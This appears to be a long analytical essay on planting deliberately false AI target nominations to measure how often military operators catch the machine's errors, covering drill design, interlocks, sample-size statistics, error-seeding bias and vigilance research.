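1. Decide what mistakes to introduce. These should not be obvious, but they should be serious enough that missing them is a sign of over-reliance. If nobody can say in advance where that threshold lies, the tester should use a range from minor to severe.
2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, while a separate test environment is safest.
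3. Run the drill and flag anyone who accepts the faulty advice.
4. Look for harm afterwards. This means undoing anything people did on the basis of the false advice, and checking whether the drill has made them anxious or too sceptical of the AI.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a warning and moving on to training if that fails. If many people fail, change the procedure or withdraw the AI.

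Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. The system would put a small medical error into perhaps one email in a thousand. A poster by Hunter and colleagues suggests blocking outgoing emails during the drill and letting managers schedule it around critical work.

Hunter and colleagues are much more cautious about drills for militaries. Their appendix describes a hypothetical drill in which operators use AI to search satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance for threats. The AI would make errors ranging from mild to potentially lethal, which the operators would have to find by checking other data. Hunter and colleagues say that such drills "must not be conducted in a real-world setting" and should instead be run in a dedicated training environment, possibly over long periods to reproduce the strain of sustained watch.

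The people who developed the general idea rule out planted nominations in live targeting. They cite only the level of risk, and their appendix does not discuss whether an interlock, a technical barrier between an approved test item and a weapon, would reduce it enough. A supporter of live planting could argue that an interlock does the same job as the blocked email, but a failed interlock could lead to a missile strike, which cannot be undone. A faulty email block might send a patient bad advice, which a second email may be able to correct.

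Evidence that the drills work is also missing. Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but report no results.

Their definition of over-reliance would also be awkward to apply to targeting. A person is over-reliant if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the tester needs to know how they would have done alone. Kahn and colleagues could measure this in their experiment with 236 West Point cadets because each cadet identified a target before receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. A Maven user, however, sees the machine's label from the start. The catch rate avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether the operator rejected the false nomination.

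### Following one lorry through the system

No armed force has published a procedure for planting nominations, so designers would have to combine methods from airports, the Houston laboratory, and Hunter and colleagues. In an invented example, a planning cell is preparing a list of targets for the following night, and the designers want its operators to see a lorry that the software has wrongly labelled a missile launcher.

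The designers start by choosing a type of error. In one example, the software had labelled a lorry a missile launcher because the drainage pipes on its back looked like missile tubes from above, and later images showed workers unloading the pipes. The designers write down the evidence that should lead an operator to reject the nomination: the lorry has no stabilising legs, and an earlier image shows it at a builders' yard. They then give the case, with no time limit, to several experienced analysts who do not know the answer. If none of them can tell that the lorry is harmless, the case cannot show whether an operator is doing the job well.

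Next, the designers insert the item after the software's detection stage and before the operator's screen, with the usual yellow box and formatting. If they put the old picture into the raw sensor feed, the software might not repeat its mistake, and everyone else using the feed would receive false data. The lorry should appear only in the chosen operator's queue, never in the shared database. If the operator searches the database for it, they will find nothing unless the software adds a matching entry that only they can see.

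The nomination also needs a time limit. If operators in this cell normally have half an hour to decide, the lorry should disappear from the queue after half an hour. A supervisor can withdraw all planted items sooner if urgent work comes in. That protects the operation but distorts the measurement, because the catch rate will mostly reflect calm periods, and operators may well miss more errors when rushed.

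If the operator approves the lorry, the interlock has to keep that approval from reaching weapons and other units. It could block items that carry a hidden test mark, but if the mark were lost, the test would become a real strike order. Letting through only nominations that carry proof of being real would be safer, because missing proof would delay a valid strike rather than cause an attack on a lorry full of pipes. The interlock's position also determines who is tested. To include the lawyers and the commander, the force must place the interlock after them, which puts it closer to the weapon.

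Immediately after the decision, the system notifies the operator that the nomination was planted. If the notice came at the end of the shift, the operator would have hours to mention the launcher to someone else. Operators who reject the lorry also need to know, or they may go on believing a suspicious vehicle is in the area. Anyone else who opened the item gets the same message.

The lorry in the picture was real, so a second decision may be necessary, just as a screener looks at a bag again. If the software has made a genuine nomination at the lorry's location, an operator must judge it from current, unaltered data. A different operator should do this, because the first has just seen a false account of the place. Whether the first operator approved or rejected the planted item should not count in that decision.

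Finally, the designers record the type of error, the operator's decision, how long it took, which sources the operator opened and whether the operator suspected a test. They also need a category for nominations that the operator neither accepted nor rejected. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Houston laboratory had no unsatisfactory results in 51 blind firearms cases, but that examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the correct answer was either "same gun" or "different guns".

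Operators can also avoid a decision by asking for more information. In a test with 100 planted nominations, operators might reject 50, ask for more information about 40 and approve 10. The catch rate would be 50% if only rejections count as catches, 90% if requests for information also count, and 83% if the designers exclude those requests from the total. Asking for more information may be the right response, but an operator who does it with every nomination is not doing the job. The designers should decide how to count these requests before they see any results.

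### Planting correct nominations as well

Planting correct nominations, or *controls*, alongside false ones would measure the over-rejection rate as well as the catch rate. Cabin baggage projection does not measure over-rejection. Hunter and colleagues use "under-reliance" to mean ignoring AI advice that is better than one's own judgement, and they largely leave it to future work.

Planting some correct items as controls also means that operators can't tell a nomination is false just by recognising that it was planted. If every planted item were false, an operator who learned to recognise them could reject them all and get a perfect score without judging a single target.

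The Houston laboratory varies the alcohol content of its blind tests. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the laboratory submitted 317 blind blood-alcohol cases between September 2015 and July 2018. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained alcohol at one of five target concentrations, from 0.08 to 0.25 grams per 100 millilitres. A targeting programme could vary its controls in the same way, with some obvious launchers and some under camouflage.

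Rejecting a machine's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. This differs from over-rejection of nominations because the correct output was a reason not to attack. Even so, a programme that taught operators only to distrust the software could make such mistakes more likely.

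Correct nominations are harder to certify than false ones. Seeing pipes come off the back of a lorry is enough to establish that it is not a launcher, but certifying a launcher as a valid target requires someone to establish what it is, whose it is and whether an attack would be lawful at that moment. Designers could replay the nomination of a launcher whose identity investigators confirmed after an earlier strike, but this again requires an interlock, since there may now be civilians around the wreck.

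A separate team might be able to avoid deception altogether by picking some of the machine's real nominations and verifying them thoroughly before the operator sees them. The operator would then judge real targets from real data, and an approval could go forward through the normal review. If the operator rejected one, the team would return it for a second opinion. The main drawback would be the delay, which could matter if the launcher moved or fired in the meantime.

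### Which settings leave time for it

*Planned targeting*, in which staff build a list of targets before an attack, is the most plausible setting. The lorry nomination could sit in a queue for half an hour because nobody intended to strike until the following night. US doctrine also includes *target vetting*, in which officials check the intelligence behind a target list. The Los Angeles Times reports that this step is optional, although a former senior intelligence official called skipping it for a campaign's opening day "unthinkable". Planting nominations just before vetting would keep them further from a strike and test whether vetting caught them.

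Even planned targeting can run short of time. Officials cited by Zee News said the pace of strikes on the first day of the Iran war had reduced the time available for checks. Planting false nominations during such a rush would take up operators' attention when they had least to spare, but pausing the programme would leave the catch rate unmeasured when commanders most needed to know it.

False nominations are harder to plant for targets that appear suddenly. If the software labelled a moving lorry as a launcher about to fire, the operator might have only minutes to respond. The force would have to reveal the false nomination almost as soon as it appeared, or risk diverting a drone or an aircraft towards the lorry.

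Air-defence crews should be shown false tracks only in a simulator or on a system with no connection to live weapons. An operator may have seconds to decide whether an approaching object is a missile or an airliner, and a false track could trigger an interceptor launch or distract the crew from a real attack. Hunter and colleagues advise testers to be less confident that they can prevent harm when people face time pressure, irreversible decisions or few fail-safes, and air defence can combine all three.

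## How many planted nominations does a sound estimate need?

About 250 planted nominations are enough to measure one unit's catch rate to within five percentage points. The measured rate applies only to errors like the planted ones, no matter how many are planted.

Suppose a unit has ten operators who together receive 100 nominations a day. Two of the 100 are planted, so each operator sees a planted nomination, or *plant*, about every five days. Suppose also that the unit's true catch rate for plants is 80%. These numbers are invented, and a real unit could be much busier.

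### The margin of error

Luck affects any count of catches. A unit that truly catches 80% of plants might catch 17 of one batch of 20 and 14 of the next. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a *95% interval*, a range calculated so that, if someone repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For a margin of *d* on either side, the number of plants required is roughly

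*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / *d*²

where *c* is the catch rate and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With a catch rate of 80% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 plants. The unit sees two a day, so it needs 123 days.

| Margin | Plants | Days for the invented unit |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 31 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 123 |
| ±2.5 points | 984 | 492 |

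Halving the margin of error takes four times as many plants. The number needed also depends on the catch rate, which nobody knows in advance. A cautious designer would therefore plan for the worst case, a catch rate of 50%, which requires 385 plants for a margin of ±5 points.

Even with a margin of five points, an interval from 75% to 85% means that operators could be missing anywhere from 15 to 25 of every 100 such errors. The estimate is also an average over four months, during which the software may be updated and half the operators may move to other posts. Planting ten nominations a day would cut the wait to 25 days, but it would interrupt operators more and might change how they behave.

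### A perfect score

If the operators catch all of the first 60 plants, the formula above gives a margin of zero. That is wrong, because operators who occasionally miss a plant could still catch 60 in a row.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report that an operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for such cases. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. If operators catch all 60 plants, the upper limit for their miss rate is therefore about 3/60, or 5%. Operators whose true miss rate was 5% would still have a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95^60), so a perfect score can't quite rule out that rate.

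To bring the limit down to 1%, the unit would have to catch 300 plants without a miss, which would take 150 days.

### Comparing two catch rates

A commander may care less about the exact rate than about whether a training course has raised it from 80% to 90%. This takes more plants, because luck affects both measurements. The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

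where *a* and *b* are the two catch rates. The 0.84 gives the test a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 80% and 90% the answer is 196, so the unit needs about 200 plants before the course and 200 after it, or some 200 days in all.

A more convenient test would compare a month of plants before the course with a month after. With 60 plants in each group, its power would be only about 34%, so about two times out of three it would fail to detect that the course had halved the number of missed errors, and somebody might then cancel the course. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 80% to 85%, would require about 900 plants in each group, which would take nearly two and a half years in all.

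### These ten operators, or operators in general?

The 246 plants measure how often these ten operators catch the machine's errors. An armed force will often want to know the rate for its operators in general, and ten people are a small sample for that, however often it tests them.

Statisticians call people tested repeatedly *clusters*, because results from the same person tend to resemble each other. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. An ICC of 0 means every operator has the same true catch rate, and an ICC of 1 means each operator catches either everything or nothing. With an average catch rate of 80%, an ICC of 0.05 means operators' true rates typically lie about nine percentage points above or below the average.

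When results are clustered, a sample of *n* plants is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

Here *m* is the number of plants per operator, and the divisor is called the *design effect*. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of a teaching trial with 20 learners per site and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs almost twice as many learners.

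In the invented unit, 246 plants are about 25 per operator. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 2.18 and the effective sample is 113, so the margin for operators in general is ±7.4 points. Quadrupling the plants to about 1,000 narrows it only to ±6.0. More plants cannot raise the effective sample above the number of operators divided by the ICC (10/0.05, or 200), so the margin never falls below about ±5.5 points. Even that is slightly optimistic, because the limit is nearer ±6.4 if the analysts have to estimate the differences between operators from the same ten people.

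Adding operators works far better than adding plants. With an ICC of 0.05, a margin of ±5 points takes:

| Operators | Plants in total | Plants per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough | – |
| 13 | About 4,300 | 330 |
| 20 | About 610 | 30 |
| 50 | About 310 | 6 |
| 100 | About 270 | 3 |

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a real case of this limit. Researchers wanted to test whether lay support workers could raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, but the region had only 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each group. Without clustering, the trial would have needed 385 women per group. A quick check is to multiply that figure by the ICC. If the result is more than the number of teams in each group, no number of women per team would be enough. With an ICC of 0.005, the result is about 2, and 22 women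 per team would have been enough. With an ICC of 0.07, also a plausible value from similar trials, the result is 27, which is more than the 20 teams available.

The same limit applies when comparing two sets of operators, such as those using different screen layouts. To tell 80% from 90% with an ICC of 0.05, each set needs more than 196 × 0.05, or 9.8, operators. Ten per set would be just enough in theory, but each operator would have to judge more than 900 plants. With twenty per set, each would need to judge only 19. The before-and-after test of a training course largely avoids this problem because it tests the same ten people both times, but its result applies only to them.

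Nobody has published an ICC for targeting operators. Buser and colleagues do not report one for airport screeners, but their reliability figures imply a value between about 0.012 and 0.024. At those values, the lowest possible margin for ten operators would be between ±2.7 and ±3.8 points, so an ICC of 0.05 may be too high. It could also be too low for a unit that mixes veterans with people who have just finished an eight-hour course.

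Plants form clusters too. If the designers make 246 plants by showing 20 old machine errors about 12 times each, and one of those errors is very easy to spot, about 12 of the results will be catches for the same reason. Reusing errors limits precision just as reusing operators does, and the remedy is a larger library of errors.

### Scoring each operator

Ranking operators takes far more plants than measuring their average. After 125 days, each operator in the unit has judged about 25 plants. An operator who caught 20 of them scores 80%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 93%. Even if all ten operators were equally skilled, luck would typically put the best and worst scores about 25 percentage points apart. A commander who sent the two lowest scorers for retraining would be choosing them almost at random.

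The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability, the degree to which scores reflect real differences, rises with the length of a test:

*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁]

In this formula, *r*₁ is the reliability of the existing test, and *r*₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. Airport screeners needed about 100 projections each to reach a reliability of 0.7. If the operators were similar, the unit would need 1,000 plants, which would take 500 days. Doubling the test to 200 plants each would raise the reliability to 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.82. Reaching 0.9, the ideal for decisions about individuals, would take 386 plants per operator and more than five years.

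If the operators differed as much as an ICC of 0.05 implies, ten of them would be a poor sample of the whole force, but they would be easier to tell apart. About 45 plants each would give a reliability of 0.7, and 100 would give 0.84. But 45 plants each would take this unit 225 days, and by then some of the ten would probably have left. For a unit of this size, individual scores seem useful only for feedback.

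### From planted errors to natural ones

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many natural ones they miss. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who borrowed it from *capture–recapture*, a method of counting wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can net some, tag them and put them back. If a second haul contains 80% of the tagged fish, it probably contains about 80% of the others too.

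*Error seeding* does the same with faults in a program. An engineer adds known faults, and a tester who does not know which they are looks for faults of any kind. The US National Bureau of Standards, or NBS, gave Mills's formula in a guide to software testing:

*E* = *I* × *S* / *K*

*E* is the estimated number of natural errors, *I* is the number of natural errors found, *S* is the number of seeded errors, and *K* is the number of seeded errors found.

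Suppose the invented unit catches 40 of its 50 plants in 25 days. It also rejects 80 nominations that later investigation confirms were natural errors. The estimate is then 100 natural errors (80 × 50 / 40), of which operators approved 20.

An estimate from so few plants is rough. The 95% interval for 40 catches out of 50 runs from 66% to 90%, so the number of natural errors could be anywhere from 89 to 121, and the number missed from 9 to 41. The range is even wider in an example from the Air Force report, where two testers each find 25 faults, four of which both found. The best estimate of the total is 156, but the 90% interval runs from 88 to 328.

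### A bias that no sample size can cure

Mills's formula is accurate only if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose operators catch 80% of plants but only 60% of natural errors. Then the 80 natural errors they caught are 60% of a total of about 133, and the unit has approved about 53 wrong targets. Its commander, applying the 80% rate to natural errors, believes it has approved 20.

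More plants would make the estimate more misleading, because the interval would narrow around the same wrong number. With 5,000 plants, nearly seven years' supply for this unit, and 4,000 catches, the estimate would still be 100 natural errors, with an interval from 99 to 101. The commander would have no way to tell from this result that the true number was 133.

Researchers have tested the assumption of equal difficulty in software, with mixed results. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 programs written independently to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions of these programs, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both the seeded errors and the programs' own errors included some that caused failures quickly and others that were very hard to find, so the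 two groups were roughly alike in difficulty. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a seeded error occasionally cancelled out a natural one.

Later and larger comparisons are less favourable. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight automatic bug-finding tools on 20 test programs, using more than 80 years of computing time in total. The tools found many of the artificial bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones. This seems to be partly because the injection software tended to put bugs near the parts of a program that run most often, which the tools tested most. Bugs injected by newer methods were harder to find, but still significantly easier than natural ones.

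*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of real and artificial errors. It tested twelve AI reviewers of code for computer chips on the same 42 chip designs, once with a real bug and once with an artificial one, which gave 504 decisions of each kind. The reviewers missed real bugs 28 times and artificial ones 9 times, so their catch rates were close, at 94.4% and 98.2%. But using the artificial bugs in Mills's formula to estimate the number of real misses would give about 9, less than a third of the true number. When reviewers catch nearly everything, a small difference in difficulty between real and artificial bugs has a large effect on the estimate of what they miss.

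None of this evidence concerns people who check targets, and most of it does not concern people at all. It does suggest that the measured catch rate is likely to be too high, because planted errors tend to be too easy to spot, as projected weapons are at airports. A force that assumed its operators caught real errors at the same rate would probably underestimate the number of wrong targets it approved.

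### Matching the machine's mix of errors

Some of the bias can come from planting the wrong mix of errors, and that part can be corrected. Suppose the invented unit's 50 plants were of two types. In 40 of them, the machine had misidentified the object, for example by taking a lorry for a missile launcher. In the other ten, the object was correct but the record was out of date, for example because a former barracks had become a school. The operators caught 36 of the 40 misidentified objects (90%) and four of the ten outdated records (40%), or 40 of the 50 plants overall (80%).

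Now suppose that 60% of the machine's natural errors are outdated records. To estimate the catch rate for natural errors, the designers should weight each type by its share of those errors:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

The weighted figure is 20 points lower than the raw one and gives the true total of 133 natural errors. Dividing the plants into types like this is called *stratification*.

The machine's known errors are a poor source for these weights, as they are for the library, because most of them are errors that operators caught. Of the 80 natural errors caught in this example, 48 were mistaken objects and 32 were outdated records. Using those proportions as weights would give a catch rate of 70%, which is still too high. A better method is to apply Mills's formula to each type separately and add the results. This gives 48 / 0.9, or about 53, mistaken objects and 32 / 0.4, or 80, outdated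 records, for a total of 133. The Air Force report proposes this method for software errors of different difficulty. If a separate team has already re-examined a random sample of old nominations to build the library, that sample could also supply the weights.

The weighted estimate is less precise, with a margin of about ±19 points, because more than half of it rests on ten plants. If the designers had planted the two types in the same proportions as the natural errors, with 20 mistaken objects and 30 outdated records, the margin would have been ±12 points with the same number of plants. The Air Force report gives an example of how well matching can work. A program contains 2,000 errors, of which 60% are easy to find, 30% are of medium difficulty and 10% are hard, and the 100 seeded errors among them have the same mix. The tester finds none of the hard errors, but the estimate of the total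 is still right because the tester also misses the hard seeded errors.

Stratification cannot correct for differences within a type. If the planted outdated records contradict a photograph on the operator's screen and the real ones contradict only a report in another database, the two will share a label but have very different catch rates. Stratification also cannot account for types of error that the designers never thought of. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of AI systems on them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A test without omissions would not have revealed this weakness. Nobody knows how closely Litvak's mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers, and a targeting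 force that had never investigated its approved nominations would likewise not know how closely its planted errors resembled the real ones.

### Counting the wrong rejections

The chip-code test shows that a catch rate can mislead on its own. Two of Mahmud's reviewers, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 98.2% and 96.5% of the buggy designs. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%. An engineer who relied on GPT-4.1 would have to recheck most of the correct designs.

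Mahmud also checked whether the reviewers had rejected buggy designs for the right reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of them but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Targeting operators could likewise record why they rejected a nomination, so that the designers could compare the reason with the planted flaw. An operator who rejected the lorry because of bad weather would not count as having recognised it as a lorry.

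Over-rejection also distorts the estimate of natural errors. A software tester who reports a fault can usually demonstrate it, but a rejected target leaves the queue, and nobody may find out whether the operator was right. In 25 days the invented unit receives 2,450 real nominations, of which 100 are natural errors and 2,350 are correct. If the operators wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones, the log will contain 47 wrong rejections as well as the 80 right ones. Someone who took all 127 for caught errors would estimate that the machine had made 159 errors instead of 100.

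If nobody can investigate the rejections, analysts can correct for this by rearranging the earlier formula for the rejection rate:

share of nominations that are false = (*R* − *r*) / (*c* − *r*)

*R* is the share of real nominations that operators reject, and *r* and *c* are again the over-rejection rate and the catch rate. With *R* at 5.2%, *r* at 2% and *c* at 80%, the estimated error rate is 4.1%, or 100 errors. This estimate is reliable only if the force knows *r* very accurately, because correct nominations are so numerous. The designers would estimate 130 errors if they thought *r* was 1%, and 69 if they thought it was 3%. Measuring an over-rejection rate of 2% to within one point takes about 750 planted correct nominations, three times as many plants as measuring the catch rate to within five points. For a unit like this, it would probably be less work to have analysts investigate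 the 127 rejections.

Planting correct nominations also uses part of the daily ration. If one of the two plants each day were correct, the unit would need 246 days instead of 123 to measure its catch rate to within five points.

### Getting an answer sooner

A force that mainly wants to know whether something is badly wrong can use a *sequential test*, in which analysts update their conclusion after every result and stop once the evidence is strong enough, rather than wait for a fixed number of plants. Suppose they want to know whether the unit catches 90% of plants, which they consider acceptable, or only 70%. A miss is three times as likely from a 70% unit as from a 90% unit (30% against 10%), so each miss multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 3. Each catch multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The analysts stop and conclude 70% if the product of these multipliers rises above 19,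 or 90% if it falls below 1/19, which keeps the risk of each wrong conclusion to about 5%.

The test would end against the unit after three misses in a row, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27, or in its favour after 12 catches in a row. On average it would need around 20 plants, or ten days, while a fixed test with the same risks would need about 40 plants. For Mills's method itself, Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, worked out correct confidence limits for both fixed and sequential testing.

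The analysts must choose the stopping rule in advance. If they run an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, but check the results five times as they come in and stop as soon as one check seems conclusive, the risk rises to about 14%.

Pooling results from many units can also help. Twenty units like the invented one would see 40 plants a day between them and reach 246 in about a week. If the units differed as much as an ICC of 0.05 implies, they would need about 610 plants, which would take 15 days. An armed force could estimate its operators' average catch rate within weeks, although each unit would need months to estimate its own.

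The average can also improve the estimate for a single unit. Bayesian analysts start with a *prior*, a statement of what they believed before seeing new results, and revise it as those results come in. Suppose other units catch 80% on average, and their true rates typically differ from that by about nine points. This prior knowledge is equivalent to about 20 plants with 16 catches. If a new unit then catches all of its first ten plants, its estimate is (16 + 10) / (20 + 10), or 87%, which is more believable than the raw score of 100%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that earlier knowledge is especially valuable when an event has not yet happened in the data, because priors meant to be neutral can then lead to conflicting conclusions.

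Pooling makes weak units harder to find. A unit that catches only four of its first ten plants has a pooled estimate of (16 + 4) / 30, or 67%, which looks mediocre, but its true rate may be far lower. A commander should see the raw count next to the pooled estimate, and a run of misses should prompt a closer look even if the pooled estimate still seems acceptable. Pooling also cannot remove the bias described earlier. If all 20 units receive plants that are too easy, their combined catch rate will be too high.

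## Do planted errors change how operators behave, and does it matter if they know?

Planted errors usually make people more alert, so a force that plants them will probably measure a higher catch rate than its operators would achieve without them. Planting makes false nominations more common, and people tend to be better at spotting things they see often. Operators may also learn from the result they see after each plant. People also try harder when they know someone may be testing them.

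How much this matters depends on how long the programme lasts. If a force plants errors permanently, the operators it measures are just as alert when they review real targets, which is a benefit. If it plants them for a month as an audit and then stops, it learns how its operators behaved that month but may overestimate how many errors they will catch afterwards.

### Artificial signals, from radar to sonar

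Vigilance research began during the Second World War, when British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that revealed German submarines, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review of this research for Sandia National Laboratories, describes his test. People watched a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank dial, and pressed a key when it made an occasional double jump. Their detections fell sharply between the first and second half-hours, then more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session.

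People who miss more signals late in a watch may be waiting for more evidence before they report one, rather than getting worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for these experiments, distinguishes between *sensitivity*, a person's ability to tell signals from everything else, and the *reporting threshold*, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a signal. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review written with tank crews in mind, sensitivity often holds steady during a watch while the threshold rises, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are.

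Planting could raise the catch rate by making operators look more carefully or by making them readier to reject any nomination, and the difference matters in targeting because the second way loses many more valid targets. In the standard model, false nominations look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With a *d*′ of 2, an operator who catches 60% of false nominations will wrongly reject 4% of correct ones. If planting only lowers the operator's threshold for rejection until the catch rate reaches 70%, the operator will wrongly reject 7%. Among 1,000 nominations, 100 of them false, that means catching ten more errors and losing 27 more valid targets. If the operator instead reached 70% by looking more carefully, which would mean a *d*′ of about 2.3, they could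 catch the same ten errors without losing any more valid targets.

By 1959 psychologists were adding artificial signals to listening and watching tasks to see whether this kept people alert. Reece (1973) reviewed this work in a master's thesis, *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, and found that the artificial signals usually helped people detect the real ones. In a 1965 experiment, though, a few artificial signals steadied performance, but a large number made it decline more over time.

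A 1964 experiment by Wilkinson partly explained the benefit. As Reece describes it, people had to distinguish 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second tones against background noise, for an hour a day over five days. Each person had three sessions without artificial signals and two with them. For some people, the 40 artificial signals were identical to the real ones, and these people received full, partial or no information about their results. Others heard 0.66-second artificial tones and always received full information.

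The identical signals improved detection of the real ones, and people did better when they knew their results, which suggests that frequency and feedback each contribute. The longer tones helped even more than the identical signals, although nobody should have confused them with real signals. People also raised more false alarms in the sessions with artificial signals, so part of the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a signal.

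The US Army had less success in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963). National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas, watched a ring of red lamps that lit up in turn and pressed a button whenever one failed to light. Some also had to respond to a separate indicator light or switch off an intense tone. The groups given these false signals did slightly worse at detecting the real ones than the group without them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, it suggests that merely breaking the monotony may not make an operator check the next target more carefully.

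The closest military precedent for planted nominations is a set of five experiments on sonar. Sonar operators spend hours looking for faint or fleeting signals, very rarely encounter real targets, and usually receive no feedback. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, added artificial targets and told people how they had done. In four experiments, people detected targets much faster with the artificial targets and feedback, and the benefit generally grew the longer they had been on watch. The fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced system.

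The change came partly from a greater willingness to report targets, but people also became better at telling targets from noise, perhaps because they spent significantly more time looking at the search display. Mackie and colleagues also showed that having more signals to find did not fully explain the gain. False alarms rose modestly, but people quickly recognised most of them and reported their mistakes.

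This is the best evidence that planting can improve a military operator's work, but it applies only partly to target review. Mackie and colleagues measured how quickly people detected targets. A sonar operator who hesitates may have another chance to notice the same submarine, while a targeting operator may make only one decision about a nomination. A sonar operator can also withdraw a false alarm after watching the display a little longer, but a valid target that a targeting operator wrongly rejects may leave the queue for good.

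### How planting changes the odds

Psychologists call the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare the *prevalence effect*. For an operator who reviews nominations, the rare things are the false ones. If *p* is the machine's own error rate and *q* is the share of nominations that are plants, the share of false nominations in the queue becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

A machine that is wrong 10% of the time hardly changes the operator's experience when a force plants errors at a rate of 2%. With a better machine, the same 2% transforms it:

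| Machine's own error rate | False share with 2% planted | Increase | False share with 0.2% planted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 1.2 times | 10.2% | 1.02 times |
| 2% | 4.0% | 2 times | 2.2% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 times | 0.7% | 1.4 times |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 times | 0.3% | 3 times |

So the more accurate the machine, the more planting errors is likely to inflate the measured catch rate. This is a problem because operators are most likely to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, which is when a commander would most want an accurate figure.

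The inflation can be large even among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, half of them cancers, they missed 12%.

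In targeting terms, the catch rate rose from 70% to 88% on the same cases. That difference may overstate the effect of prevalence alone, since the radiologists in the special session presumably knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. The figures are also imprecise, because with 50 cancers, a catch rate of 70% has a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. The study does show that people can insert known cases into real professional work slowly enough to measure a much lower catch rate than a concentrated test would give.

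Other experiments give conflicting results on how much prevalence matters. Reece cites one review that concluded that frequent signals improve detection and another, published two years later, that found no effect. Many of the experiments changed several things at once. In one, people detected about 90% of the signals when harmless events came slowly, but about 30% when harmless events came much faster and the number of signals stayed the same. Detection may have fallen because signals were a smaller share of events, or because people had less time for each event. A force that doubles the length of its target queue without adding operators would likewise change both.

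The difficulty of the task may explain some of the disagreement. Bergum and Lehr tested two signal rates, 24 and 6 an hour, on two displays. Trainees detected 82.2% of signals on the ring of lamps and 94.9% on a meter with a moving needle. The higher rate improved detection on the lamps but not on the meter. If the same holds for targeting, planting would inflate the catch rate more for subtle errors than for errors nearly every operator notices, such as an empty car park labelled as a launcher.

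There are two ways to keep the inflation small, and both have serious drawbacks. One is to plant very rarely. If the machine is wrong 0.5% of the time, planting about one nomination in 2,000 raises the number of false nominations by a tenth. The invented unit that receives 100 nominations a day would then see a plant every 20 days, and would need more than 13 years to collect the 246 plants required for a margin of five percentage points. Twenty such units together could collect them in about eight months.

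The other is to plant correct nominations too, in the same proportion as the machine produces them. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, planting nine correct nominations for every false one leaves the share of false nominations unchanged. The 246 false plants would then need 2,214 correct ones. For a machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time, each false plant would need 199 correct ones, which is hardly practical.

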